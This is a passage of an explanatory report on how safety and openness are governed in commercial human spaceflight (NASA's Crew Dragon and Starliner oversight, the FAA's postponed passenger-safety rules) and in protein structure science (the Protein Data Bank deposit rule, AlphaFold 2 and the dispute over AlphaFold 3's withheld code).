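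SpaceX argued that its method was safer overall. Under the old method, technicians helped the astronauts into their seats beside a fully fuelled rocket. Under SpaceX's, the technicians leave before fuelling begins, and the crew sits inside a capsule whose escape engines are already armed. In August 2018 NASA accepted the plan, on condition that SpaceX first demonstrate the loading procedure five times with the version of the rocket that would carry crews. SpaceX also redesigned the helium tanks that had caused the explosion. NASA gave up its old rule only after SpaceX had supplied an argument and evidence, which the accident had shown to be important.

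In March 2019 a Crew Dragon flew to the station and back without a crew. On April 20, the same capsule blew up on a test stand in Florida as SpaceX was preparing to fire its escape engines. Nobody was hurt. SpaceX led the inquiry, with NASA taking part, and announced the probable cause in July. A leaking valve had let a small amount of liquid oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, into a helium line. When the system pressurised, the helium drove the liquid into a titanium valve at high speed and the titanium caught fire. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until pressure bursts them, and in January 2020 it tested an escape from a rocket in flight. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, estimated that the explosion delayed the company by three or four months.

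Ground testing had worked as intended by exposing a fault in the system meant to save astronauts. The public learned much less than NASA did. People first heard of the explosion through a newspaper photographer's picture of the orange smoke, taken from a nearby beach, and then through a leaked video. Neither SpaceX nor NASA published the full investigation.

### Boeing's Starliner

Starliner's record gave NASA several reasons to hesitate before putting people aboard. In December 2019, software errors kept an uncrewed Starliner from reaching the station. A second uncrewed flight docked in May 2022. Thrusters failed on both flights, and ground tests before the first had shown that they might get hotter than their approved limits. According to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, an audit a month before the 2019 flight warned that NASA was letting both companies postpone items they were supposed to demonstrate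 without a crew, which could raise the risk of a serious failure. NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating question.

On June 6, 2024, as Starliner approached the station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, five of its thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward and had limited control of its orientation. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, gives the most detailed account of NASA's later investigation. The investigators approved of the decision to continue to the station, because backing away or heading straight home could have made the thruster problem worse. Seals inside the propellant valves had swollen and restricted the flow, and helium was leaking from the system that feeds the thrusters.

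Wilmore and Williams had expected to stay for about ten days. Boeing thought Starliner could bring them back, but after a summer of argument NASA refused, and the capsule landed in New Mexico in September with nobody aboard. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one working thruster to steer the capsule in one of the directions it needed. The investigators found that a crew would have died if that one had failed too. The astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days.

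NASA eventually used its right to refuse, against the wishes of the company that owned the vehicle. It could do so because it had another supplier, SpaceX, which launched its next capsule with two empty seats for the return journey.

Before the launch NASA had been far less willing to say no. Its investigation team finished its report in November 2025 after 66 interviews, and the agency published 312 pages on February 19, 2026. The team named three root causes, and none of them was a piece of hardware:

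- NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" when it set up the contract, and so knew too little about the vehicle it was accepting.
- Boeing had done poor systems engineering, the work of making sure that parts function together, which left the thrusters operating outside their approved range.
- NASA's commercial crew office wanted two successful suppliers so badly that it accepted more risk.

The agreements for the early design work explain much of the first cause. They barred NASA's engineers from giving feedback at key stages or insisting that Boeing address their comments, according to a passage quoted in *NASA on Starliner*, a post on Robert Zimmerman's space blog. The June 2026 audit found that NASA also never used a contract clause that gave it some access to Boeing's flight simulator data, so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulator. Some staff told the investigators that NASA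 seemed to have to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Others described yelling in meetings. Scientific American reported that engineers outside Boeing and the commercial crew office felt shut out of the data.

Constant deadlines made all of this worse. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026).

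Zimmerman instead concludes from the report that the fault lies with Boeing and that NASA should simply stop buying from it, since SpaceX had the same freedom and produced a capsule that works. He is right that the contract alone cannot explain the failure. SpaceX was also about three years late, though partly because in the programme's early years Congress gave it less than NASA had asked for. But NASA has to know that a supplier is bad before it can drop it, and it found out about Boeing with two people aboard Starliner, even though it had the legal means to learn much of this earlier. Dropping Boeing would also leave NASA with one supplier, and it could refuse to bring the astronauts home on Starliner only because it had two.

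### Who investigates, and who gets to read the findings

The safety panel's verdict on Starliner changed as more information came out. Its report on 2024 commended NASA's handling of the flight, according to Richard Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. In December 2025 one of its members, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt, said that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after the docking, because this would have made clear who had to decide about the crew's return. NASA declared a Type A mishap only when it published the investigation. Type A is its most serious class, but it covers any accident that costs over $2 million or sends a craft out of control. The inspector general counted 21 months between the flight and the classification and blamed ambiguous rules.

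According to NASA, the panel recommended in its 2025 annual report, released in February 2026, that the agency require mishaps to be declared promptly, rethink how it buys human spaceflight and reconsider its riskiest lunar mission. The panel also warned that service contracts make it unclear who is accountable for safety, as budget cuts reduce NASA's staff to the smallest number since 1960, according to SpaceQ. The staffing cuts are probably the more serious problem, because NASA needs engineers to carry out the inspections its contracts allow.

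Public access to findings has varied a great deal from one accident to another:

| Accident | Who led the inquiry | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenger*, 1986 (seven killed) | Presidential commission | Televised hearings and a full report after four months |
| *Columbia*, 2003 (seven killed) | Independent board | Public hearings and a full report after seven months |
| Falcon 9 cargo flight, 2015 | SpaceX | The company's explanation after three weeks; a summary of NASA's separate review after 32 months |
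| Crew Dragon ground test, 2019 | SpaceX, with NASA | The company's explanation after three months |
| Starliner uncrewed flight, 2019 | NASA and Boeing jointly | A summary, with the full list of recommendations withheld |
| Starliner crewed flight, 2024 | NASA team | A redacted report after 20 months |

The 2015 case shows most clearly why it matters who leads an investigation. A Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the station broke apart two minutes after launch. The FAA had licensed the flight, and its rules let SpaceX investigate its own accident, with SpaceX employees filling nearly all the seats on the board. The company concluded that a steel strut had snapped at a fraction of its rated load and freed a helium bottle inside an oxygen tank, and pointed to a defect in the supplier's part. NASA's own review agreed that the strut had probably failed, but blamed SpaceX for choosing an industrial-grade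 part, ignoring the manufacturer's recommended safety margin and testing the part too little. NASA first said it would publish a summary, then said it had no obligation to. It released one in March 2018, after Congress told it to, and for the nearly three years before that the only public explanation was the one that favoured the company.

This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because nobody died in the accidents they investigated. A 2005 law requires the president to appoint an independent commission if a U.S. spacecraft carrying people under a government contract is lost or anyone aboard dies, so a fatal accident on Crew Dragon would lead to an inquiry much like the one for *Columbia*. The difference in openness applies to near misses, which can teach something before anyone is hurt.

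NASA has not always been open about its own vehicles either. Orion's heat shield lost chunks of material in more than 100 places on an uncrewed flight in 2022, but the public did not see photographs of the damage until an inspector general's report in May 2024.

Isaacman's decision to publish the Starliner report was a rare step for the commercial crew office. Lori Garver, a former deputy administrator who helped design the commercial contracts, said in a Reuters story by Joey Roulette that safety and public trust would be higher if earlier administrations had done the same. But NASA and Boeing agreed on the redactions. Much of the text on the thrusters and helium leaks is blacked out, along with most of the pictures, while the pages on management are largely intact, so readers can learn about personal conflicts more easily than about why the thrusters failed. Boeing has a legitimate interest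 in protecting its designs, and NASA let the company keep them secret because it was buying a service instead of a vehicle.

### One working capsule, and two landers still in development

In late 2026 Crew Dragon was the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to the station. On September 28, NASA and Boeing announced that they would launch Starliner without a crew in December or January and, if that flight went well, with astronauts in mid-2028 (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives the month of the uncrewed launch as January 2027. Boeing is replacing valves and redesigning the seals that swelled. It also has to fix a lack of backup in the system for leaving orbit. That flaw dated from early in the design, but engineers identified it only shortly before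 the 2024 launch.

A first regular crew in 2028 would leave Boeing about two years of work before the station retires in 2030. NASA still wants a second supplier, partly because SpaceX plans to phase out Crew Dragon and its Falcon 9 rocket in the 2030s, when private space stations may need transport. That reason is sensible, but the investigators found that wanting a second supplier had distorted NASA's judgement in 2024. Isaacman has promised that no crew will fly on Starliner until NASA understands and corrects the technical faults and the propulsion system is fully qualified.

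NASA depends on private companies even more heavily for the Moon. It owns the Orion spacecraft, but Orion cannot land there. SpaceX won a lander contract in 2021, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin won one in 2023. Each company will own its lander and sell NASA landings. NASA has committed nearly $7 billion so far and expects to spend more than $18 billion by 2030, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. Fixed prices have limited cost growth to 6 percent on the SpaceX contract and less than 1 percent on Blue Origin's.

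The schedule and the safety case look weaker. The inspector general reported in March 2026 that SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket, would not be ready for a landing in June 2027, and NASA is now aiming for 2028. In February Isaacman added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing, which partly achieves the balance of risk the safety panel had asked for. Starship has made progress, and on September 28, 2026, it carried a new generation of SpaceX's Starlink satellites into space and splashed down north of Hawaii after three hours. The lander still has to refuel in orbit from a series of tanker flights before it can leave for the Moon.

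SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the auditors also found that the uncrewed demonstration landings would omit some of what a real mission requires. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship gives the crew enough manual control, which is required for human rating and is an important means of survival if the automatic systems fail. Blue Origin had not settled the question for its own lander. NASA has no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon, according to audit passages quoted by ArcaMax. NASA could wait until Starliner had reached the station before rejecting it and sending another capsule, but it would have to reject a lunar lander before the astronauts left lunar orbit.

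## Private passengers and the law that postpones safety rules

NASA's power to reject a spacecraft protects only the people NASA sends. Private customers also fly on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, and on short Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic flights that reach the edge of space without entering orbit. No government agency has to judge whether those flights are safe enough for the people aboard. A 2004 law created a learning period during which the FAA may not set most standards for their safety.

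The market is still small. By late August 2024, Blue Origin had carried 40 passengers, Virgin Galactic 23 and SpaceX 15, according to the magazine Aerospace America.

### What the FAA checks and what passengers sign

The FAA licenses commercial launches and reentries to protect people and property not involved in the flight. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that even the FAA's rules for flights with people aboard mostly serve this purpose. Crew members with safety-critical jobs need a medical certificate and emergency training, because a pilot who passes out could crash into a town. The company must be able to detect smoke, put out a cabin fire and keep the air breathable so that the crew can keep flying, which also protects passengers in the same cabin.

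The FAA's requirements on crew qualifications and training do not apply when the crew cannot endanger the public. The agency decided that this was the case for Blue Origin's New Shepard, because the capsule flies itself and nobody aboard can change its path.

Passengers get a warning instead, under a system called informed consent. The company must tell them in writing that the flight could kill or disable them, that it carries known and unknown hazards, and that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must also give the safety record of its own type of vehicle and of all others that have carried people. Passengers can ask questions before they sign. FAA inspectors sometimes sit in on the discussion and otherwise check the paperwork.

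The company does not have to estimate the risk of the flight itself, and a short safety record like Crew Dragon's is a poor substitute for an estimate. COMSTAC, the FAA's industry advisory committee, asked the agency for a consistent way to express the risk in terms laypeople could understand. It also wanted to exclude foreign accidents from the record, arguing that the data may be unreliable.

Passengers and the government also waive most claims against each other, whoever is at fault, and passengers and the company sign similar waivers. Lawsuits often put pressure on industries with few rules, but Congress has weakened that pressure here too.

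### A pause that Congress kept extending

Congress passed the law in 2004, the year SpaceShipOne, a small spaceplane built by Scaled Composites, made the first private crewed spaceflight. It gave the Department of Transportation, and through it the FAA, authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but delayed most of that authority for eight years so that the new industry could develop without burdensome rules.

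Congress moved the end date of the pause on safety rules from 2012 to 2015, then to 2023, and then by short extensions to January 1, 2025. In 2023 and 2024 a House bill proposed extending the pause until 2031, and a Senate bill proposed five more years. Congress extended it by three years in the defence act it passed in December 2024. If the current end date holds, the pause will have lasted 23 years instead of the original eight.

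The FAA kept some powers throughout, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). It can restrict or ban a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so, but it must identify the event when it proposes the rule. It can also regulate the crew to protect the public, as it does by requiring medical checks and training.

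After an accident, the FAA can ban a part or practice that has already proved dangerous, but it cannot make every company show that its craft can survive foreseeable failures, which NASA requires for certification. The FAA's authority also stops once a craft reaches orbit and resumes only at reentry, so it did not cover Starliner's thruster failures near the space station. By May 2025, only one event had met the legal test for such a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service.

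### The SpaceShipTwo accident

That event happened on October 31, 2014, over the Mojave Desert in California. Scaled Composites was testing SpaceShipTwo, a larger spaceplane it had built for Virgin Galactic. The craft's tail could fold upwards to slow its descent. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail too early, while the craft was still accelerating. The force of the air then folded the tail and tore the craft apart. Alsbury died and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was seriously injured.

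The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the inquiry, blamed Scaled Composites for failing to guard against a single human error that could destroy the craft. The FAA had earlier noticed that the company's hazard analysis did not deal properly with human error, but it waived the requirement, partly because it judged that doing so would not endanger the public. That may have been reasonable given what the FAA was supposed to protect, but it shows how a regulator can see a gap in a safety analysis and have little reason to insist on closing it.

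The FAA could have written a rule afterwards but did not, and the board recommended no new regulations. This weakens the claim that an accident during the learning period would automatically bring rules, though a test pilot's death probably put less pressure on Congress and the FAA than a paying passenger's would.

The accident remains the only fatal one. No tourist or government astronaut had died on a commercial spaceflight by November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). An earlier report by the service put the catastrophic failure rate at 2.78 percent, or one in 36, for suborbital flights and zero for orbital ones. The suborbital rate is more than seven times NASA's limit for missions to the International Space Station. But the one accident happened on a test flight without passengers, and one accident in 36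 flights is consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. The record is too short to show whether suborbital flights are safe.

### Standards the companies were meant to write

Congress expected the industry to use the pause to develop its own safety standards. In 2015 it told the FAA to help companies agree on voluntary standards that future regulations could draw on. The following year ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries, set up a committee for commercial spaceflight with the FAA taking part.

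By September 2023 the committee had published one new standard specifically about protecting people aboard. It covers failure tolerance in suborbital vehicles, which is the ability to survive a fault or mistake. The 2014 accident had exposed a lack of this tolerance. That October and November the committee published three more standards, on medical qualifications for suborbital passengers, the design of crewed suborbital vehicles and survival in orbital vehicles. Between 2019 and 2021, ASTM and other bodies also published 35 standards that could apply to human spaceflight but were not necessarily written for it.

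The GAO called progress on occupant safety slow. FAA officials did not know how many standards the companies were using because the agency does not collect that information. COMSTAC had concluded that use was minimal. Three companies told the GAO that the FAA had contributed little at the committee's meetings. FAA officials acknowledged that they were short of staff and promised to do more.

All seven companies that the GAO interviewed described taking precautions that no rule requires. Six gave or planned to give extra training, four had added or planned to add safety features to their vehicles, and two had adopted a system of rechecking the whole vehicle after any design change. One company said that a fatal accident could hurt the whole space tourism industry. These are the companies' own accounts, but the concern about accidents is believable.

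In a 2023 study for the FAA, the research organisation RAND reported that new space companies may lack safety expertise and that established ones may keep accident data to themselves for competitive reasons. Airlines that volunteer safety data to the government have specific legal protection against its release, whereas space companies rely on general exemptions for trade secrets. Congress could extend the airline protection to them without ending the learning period that postpones safety rules. George Nield, who ran the FAA's space office from 2008 to 2018 and later flew on New Shepard, told Aerospace America that it would be tragic if each company had to learn for itself what another had already learned the hard way.

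The FAA's recommended practices come closest to a shared set of lessons. The FAA revised them in September 2023, for the first time in nine years, with extensive help from NASA, including staff from its commercial crew office. The revision passes some of NASA's experience on to companies that never sold NASA a seat. The guidance is voluntary, and the FAA lists ionizing radiation and medical limits for passengers among the document's notable omissions.

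### The argument over readiness

In 2023 RAND and the FAA concluded that the learning period could end. RAND found no sign that the period itself had helped the industry develop standards or prepare for regulation. The FAA argued that regulations stating the required level of safety, but not the design, would give standards writers a target. It first convened an industry committee that April and expected to publish a final rule about five years later.

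The companies on COMSTAC, including every American operator of crewed commercial spacecraft, unanimously wanted to keep the learning period. A senior SpaceX executive said that premature rules risked "freezing the industry at an early stage". The vice president for space policy at the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, told Aerospace America that rules written now would follow the designs of vehicles already flying and so favour their makers.

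Rules can lock in old designs, as NASA's rule against fuelling with the crew aboard might have done, but the FAA had proposed to regulate results rather than designs. The claim that the rules would favour established companies is also a little odd, since those companies were among the opponents.

Janet Kavandi, a former astronaut and former president of the spaceplane company Sierra Space, argued in the same article that a vehicle remains experimental until one design has made several hundred flights. By that standard the Space Shuttle, which flew 135 times in 30 years, was always experimental. American companies flew people 12 times in 2023, so 300 flights at that rate would take 25 years even if every one used the same vehicle. If each flight carried the maximum risk NASA allows, 1 in 270, the chance of losing at least one crew in 300 flights would be 67 percent. But Kavandi thought the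 government could already require basic protections, such as seats and restraints that hold during launch and reentry.

Neither side can prove its case because nobody has defined readiness in a measurable way. In 2017 the FAA listed indicators such as why people fly, how many companies there are and how far they have developed standards. It set no thresholds and later admitted that the indicators lacked specific and measurable metrics. RAND said the indicators did not allow a scientifically valid assessment. COMSTAC said readiness would come when flights were routine and frequent, which "could take decades".

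The FAA convened its committee of industry representatives and specialists in April 2023 to advise on how to regulate. Axiom Space, which organises private trips to orbit, co-chaired the committee with the FAA, and Boeing, Virgin Galactic and Sierra Space were members, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Membership List* (2023). The committee reported in April 2025, four months after Congress extended the learning period. It saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework" and suggested that standards were developing slowly because the industry had grown very little.

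That explanation is hard to reconcile with the flight record. Commercial flights with people aboard rose from one in 2020 to 12 in 2023, and more took place between 2021 and May 2025 than in the previous 17 years. The industry was still tiny, so the committee could fairly call it immature. But a threshold matters because, without one, 12 flights a year can count as either rapid growth or hardly any.

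Some people would rather compare costs and benefits than ask about readiness, and the FAA would have to make that comparison anyway. Suppose 12 flights a year each carry four people and have a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone aboard, and a rule halves that risk. The rule would save 0.24 lives a year on average (48 × 0.01 × 0.5). At $13 million a life, roughly the figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is about $3 million a year. This would justify cheap rules like Kavandi's, but probably not a certification programme on NASA's scale.

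The companies' better argument is that the FAA's space office has too few staff to take on new rules. It had fewer employees than authorised in eight of the nine years before the GAO's report. It had filled five of the ten posts it was recruiting for with human spaceflight work in mind, and could not attract enough suitable candidates for four. Moving staff to work on new rules could delay licences. But officials told the GAO that they could not hire people for duties the law did not yet allow, and that uncertainty about when the learning period would end led them to give occupant safety a lower priority. Extending the period because the FAA lacks expertise therefore makes it more likely that the FAA will still lack expertise at the next deadline.

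Rules would still take years to write after the period ended. Wayne Monteith, who led the space office from 2019 to 2022, estimated that writing a regulation takes about five years, so rules begun in January 2028 would arrive around 2033. The FAA's *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024), which added requirements for flights with government astronauts, took effect only in November 2024, although the law behind it dated from 2015. Monteith wanted to start writing rules before an accident, because a celebrity passenger's death could lead to demands for rushed, badly designed ones.

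The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that wrote a proposed safety framework for the FAA, thinks regulators could already work on data collection, best practices and safety culture. Nield proposed letting companies choose among several ways to show that they are safe, including NASA certification, industry standards or the FAA's recommended practices.

The government is currently focused on risk to the public rather than to passengers. In November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to its licensing rules, following a 2025 executive order to streamline them. All three concern public risk, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One would let companies show that a vehicle falling out of orbit uncontrolled would break into pieces too small to cause multiple casualties, saving each applicant an estimated $5,777. The US Department of Transportation's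 *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announces a larger overhaul in 2027 and a hiring drive for the space office. The hiring could ease the staff shortage that companies complain about, but the overhaul will need the same staff just as the learning period is due to end.

The FAA has also lost its standing sources of industry advice. It ended COMSTAC in 2025, and the rulemaking committee dissolved after issuing a report that recommended a permanent successor. The agency still has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it. Congress removed a similar duty for aviation in 1996, after a high-profile crash.

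### One capsule under two sets of rules

Crew Dragon allows an unusually direct comparison, because SpaceX flies it for both NASA and private customers.

| | NASA astronauts | Private passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the risk is acceptable | NASA, which can refuse to fly | SpaceX and the passengers |
| Limit on the risk of losing the crew | 1 in 270 for a 210-day station mission | None |
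| Review of changes to the vehicle | NASA reviews safety for the crew | The FAA reviews safety for the public |
| Government oversight in orbit | NASA, through its contract | None from the FAA |

In practice, private passengers benefit from NASA's safety standards. When SpaceX applied for its first licence to fly people, in 2020, it generally cited those standards to show that it met the FAA's rules, and it did much the same for later flights. FAA officials told the GAO that NASA's standards generally met or exceeded what they required. A company would gain little by developing a second, less safe capsule for tourists, so private passengers also benefit from NASA's funding and testing.

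COMSTAC wanted the consent rules to reflect this by treating NASA's certification as certification by the US government. The current warning seems misleading for a private crew going to the station in a capsule that NASA has certified for that trip, but it is accurate for other journeys. In September 2024 Jared Isaacman, then still a private customer, commanded a Crew Dragon flight that climbed to about 870 miles, more than three times the station's altitude. He and a SpaceX engineer then made the first private spacewalk. NASA's certificate did not cover that mission, and the FAA had no authority over the spacewalk.

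Private passengers do not have NASA's right to refuse a vehicle. A passenger who doubts its safety can only decline to board, without NASA's access to the engineering data and with no second capsule available. SpaceX could also make a change that affects only the people on board without having to show the FAA that they would be as safe as before. It may not intend to, but its use of NASA's standards on private flights depends on its own choice and on NASA remaining a major customer.

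Passengers on New Shepard and Virgin Galactic's spaceplanes benefit less from NASA's safety requirements, because NASA has not certified either vehicle to carry its astronauts. Private space stations could widen this gap in protection. NASA hopes to rent room on them, and its contracts could set safety terms that also protect paying guests. On a station without NASA as a tenant, no federal agency has the authority to set safety rules for the people living there. In 2023, the Biden administration proposed giving the FAA that authority, but Congress did not act.

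## AlphaFold and the public archive of protein structures

Biologists who publish the structure of a protein have to put their data in a free public archive. Journals have enforced this for about 30 years, without a statute or a regulator. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained its AlphaFold programs on the archive, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures better than any academic group could. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 but published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that DeepMind launched, has since built what looks like a better system and kept its methods secret.

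### The Protein Data Bank and its deposit rule

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, quickly and cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. In X-ray crystallography, the traditional method, experimenters grow a crystal of the protein and work out where its atoms are from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. By 2021 experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes AlphaFold 2. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to predict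 the shape from the sequence alone.

Crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, with seven structures. At the time, sharing a structure meant mailing boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes. Helen Berman, who helped to set up the archive, and her coauthors Vallat and Lawson recall in *The data universe of structural biology* (2020) that scientists already expected the data to help with predicting structures. Depositing data was voluntary, and the archive's second head, Tom Koetzle, wrote to crystallographers to encourage deposits.

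In the 1980s some crystallographers began to demand that journals make depositing structures a condition of publication. Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines that recommended depositing the positions of a protein's atoms. The guidelines let authors delay the release and made depositing the underlying measurements optional. Nearly all the relevant journals gradually made deposit compulsory. In the early 1990s an institute of the NIH became the first funder to require deposit by its grantees, according to Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2014), in *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*.

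The rule became stricter in 2008, when depositing the experimental data became compulsory. That same year, scientists faced allegations of fabricating 12 published structures. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.8 percent of the crystal structures submitted between 2011 and 2013 came with both the model and the experimental data. Today authors must agree to release everything when their article appears, and they can hold data back for a year at most, according to wwPDB's *Instructions to Journals*. Under PDBj's *Pre print policy*, the archive also releases an entry if it is cited in a preprint, a draft posted online before peer review.

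The rule is less demanding than the Bermuda Principles, which required genome centres to release their data within a day. Crystallographers can wait until their paper is out and their credit is secure. Breaches are also easy to spot, because a manuscript should include the archive's code for each structure. These features probably explain much of the near-perfect compliance. Joosten and colleagues thought the rule was too weak, because reviewers often had to judge a structure without seeing the data.

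Data centres in the United States, Europe and Japan now run the archive together as the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB). Governments and charities provide almost all of their funding, which each centre has to win again every three to five years. The archive held more than 160,000 structures by 2020. This public consortium collects structures but does not predict them. The scientists who tried to predict them worked in separate, competing university groups.

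### A blind contest and its score

Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested those groups by asking them to predict structures that experimenters have recently solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes how the organisers send out the sequences and give the groups three weeks to return predictions, which assessors compare with the experimental results. Because the experimental structures are not yet public, nobody can adjust a method to fit them. The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

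CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure the distance between them at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, then within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and average the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. A prediction with 78 percent of atoms within 1 ångström, 94 percent within 2, 98 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 92.5.

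AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 contest was 92.4, about as accurate as experiments. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next-best predictions scored below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group. AlphaFold 2 also averaged 0.91 over all 87 targets on the TM-score, a common measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The best university group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, averaged 0.74, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*.

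The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said during the contest that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". The assessors then knew the group only by its number, 427. One laboratory responded by entering an extra target from its own work, a receptor from the membrane of a single-celled organism. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it and the next-best groups about 55. CASP was a much more reliable measure of who was ahead than anything available in the genome race, where each side could choose its own definition of finishing. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said afterwards that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem for single proteins.

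### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It makes a prediction roughly as follows:

1. It searches public databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close.
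2. It builds two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. The network passes information between the tables through 48 blocks of calculations. It checks the pairs in threes, because the distances must be consistent: if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C.
3. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, places all the pieces at the same starting point, and shifts and rotates them until they form a structure.
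4. It feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
5. It estimates how reliable the prediction is for each amino acid.

DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. The team used this network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the predictions rated as reliable. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from the archive. Each round of training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. A well-funded university could probably have afforded that, though not necessarily all the earlier experiments.

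No university or company could have replaced the public data. The archive's structures alone were enough to train a highly accurate network, and also training on the extra predictions improved it. The sequence databases mattered too, because accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections that include sequences from soil and seawater, the average CASP score dropped by 6.1 points. The project had compiled one of those collections from public sequences and released it, and several competing CASP teams used it.

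### Free code and a free database

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in July 2021, together with open-source code. A week later it published predictions for nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), written with scientists at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), an intergovernmental centre near Cambridge, England. The paper reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. Ewan Birney of EMBL-EBI, who had helped to lead the protest against Celera's terms of access in 2000, was a co-author. The two organisations put the predictions in a free database, the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which by their count now holds more than 260 million.

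DeepMind, a private company, overtook public researchers and also adopted their norms. It had little to lose by adopting them, since it was not yet selling drugs or predictions, and it gained a great deal of scientific prestige. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The database has also outlasted the team that built it. In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Jumper had already announced a move to Anthropic, another AI company, and other members had gone to Isomorphic Labs or to other projects at Google. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the database and the prediction website stayed open. Because the database has a public institute as a partner, it is less vulnerable to the company's changing priorities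 than Celera's website was.

### AlphaFold 3 appears without its code

On May 8, 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* in *Nature*. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including potential drugs. According to the paper, all the scientific data used to train and test it were freely available from public sources, and the structures came from the Protein Data Bank. Readers got pseudocode instead of the program, a detailed outline of the calculations that a programmer would have to turn into working software. They could also use a website that allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and accepted only certain small molecules.

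Emails were flying between structural biologists within an hour, as Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. On May 14 she and several colleagues sent *Nature* a protest letter, which more than 1,000 scientists eventually signed. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes its main complaints:

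- The paper claimed that AlphaFold 3 could handle new drug-like molecules, but the website did not accept them, so nobody outside could test the claim.
- Ten predictions a day were too few to check the other claims or to use the program on a large scale.
- Turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and the result might still be impossible to validate.
- *Nature* had not enforced its own policy. One of the letter's authors, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked repeatedly for the code without getting it.

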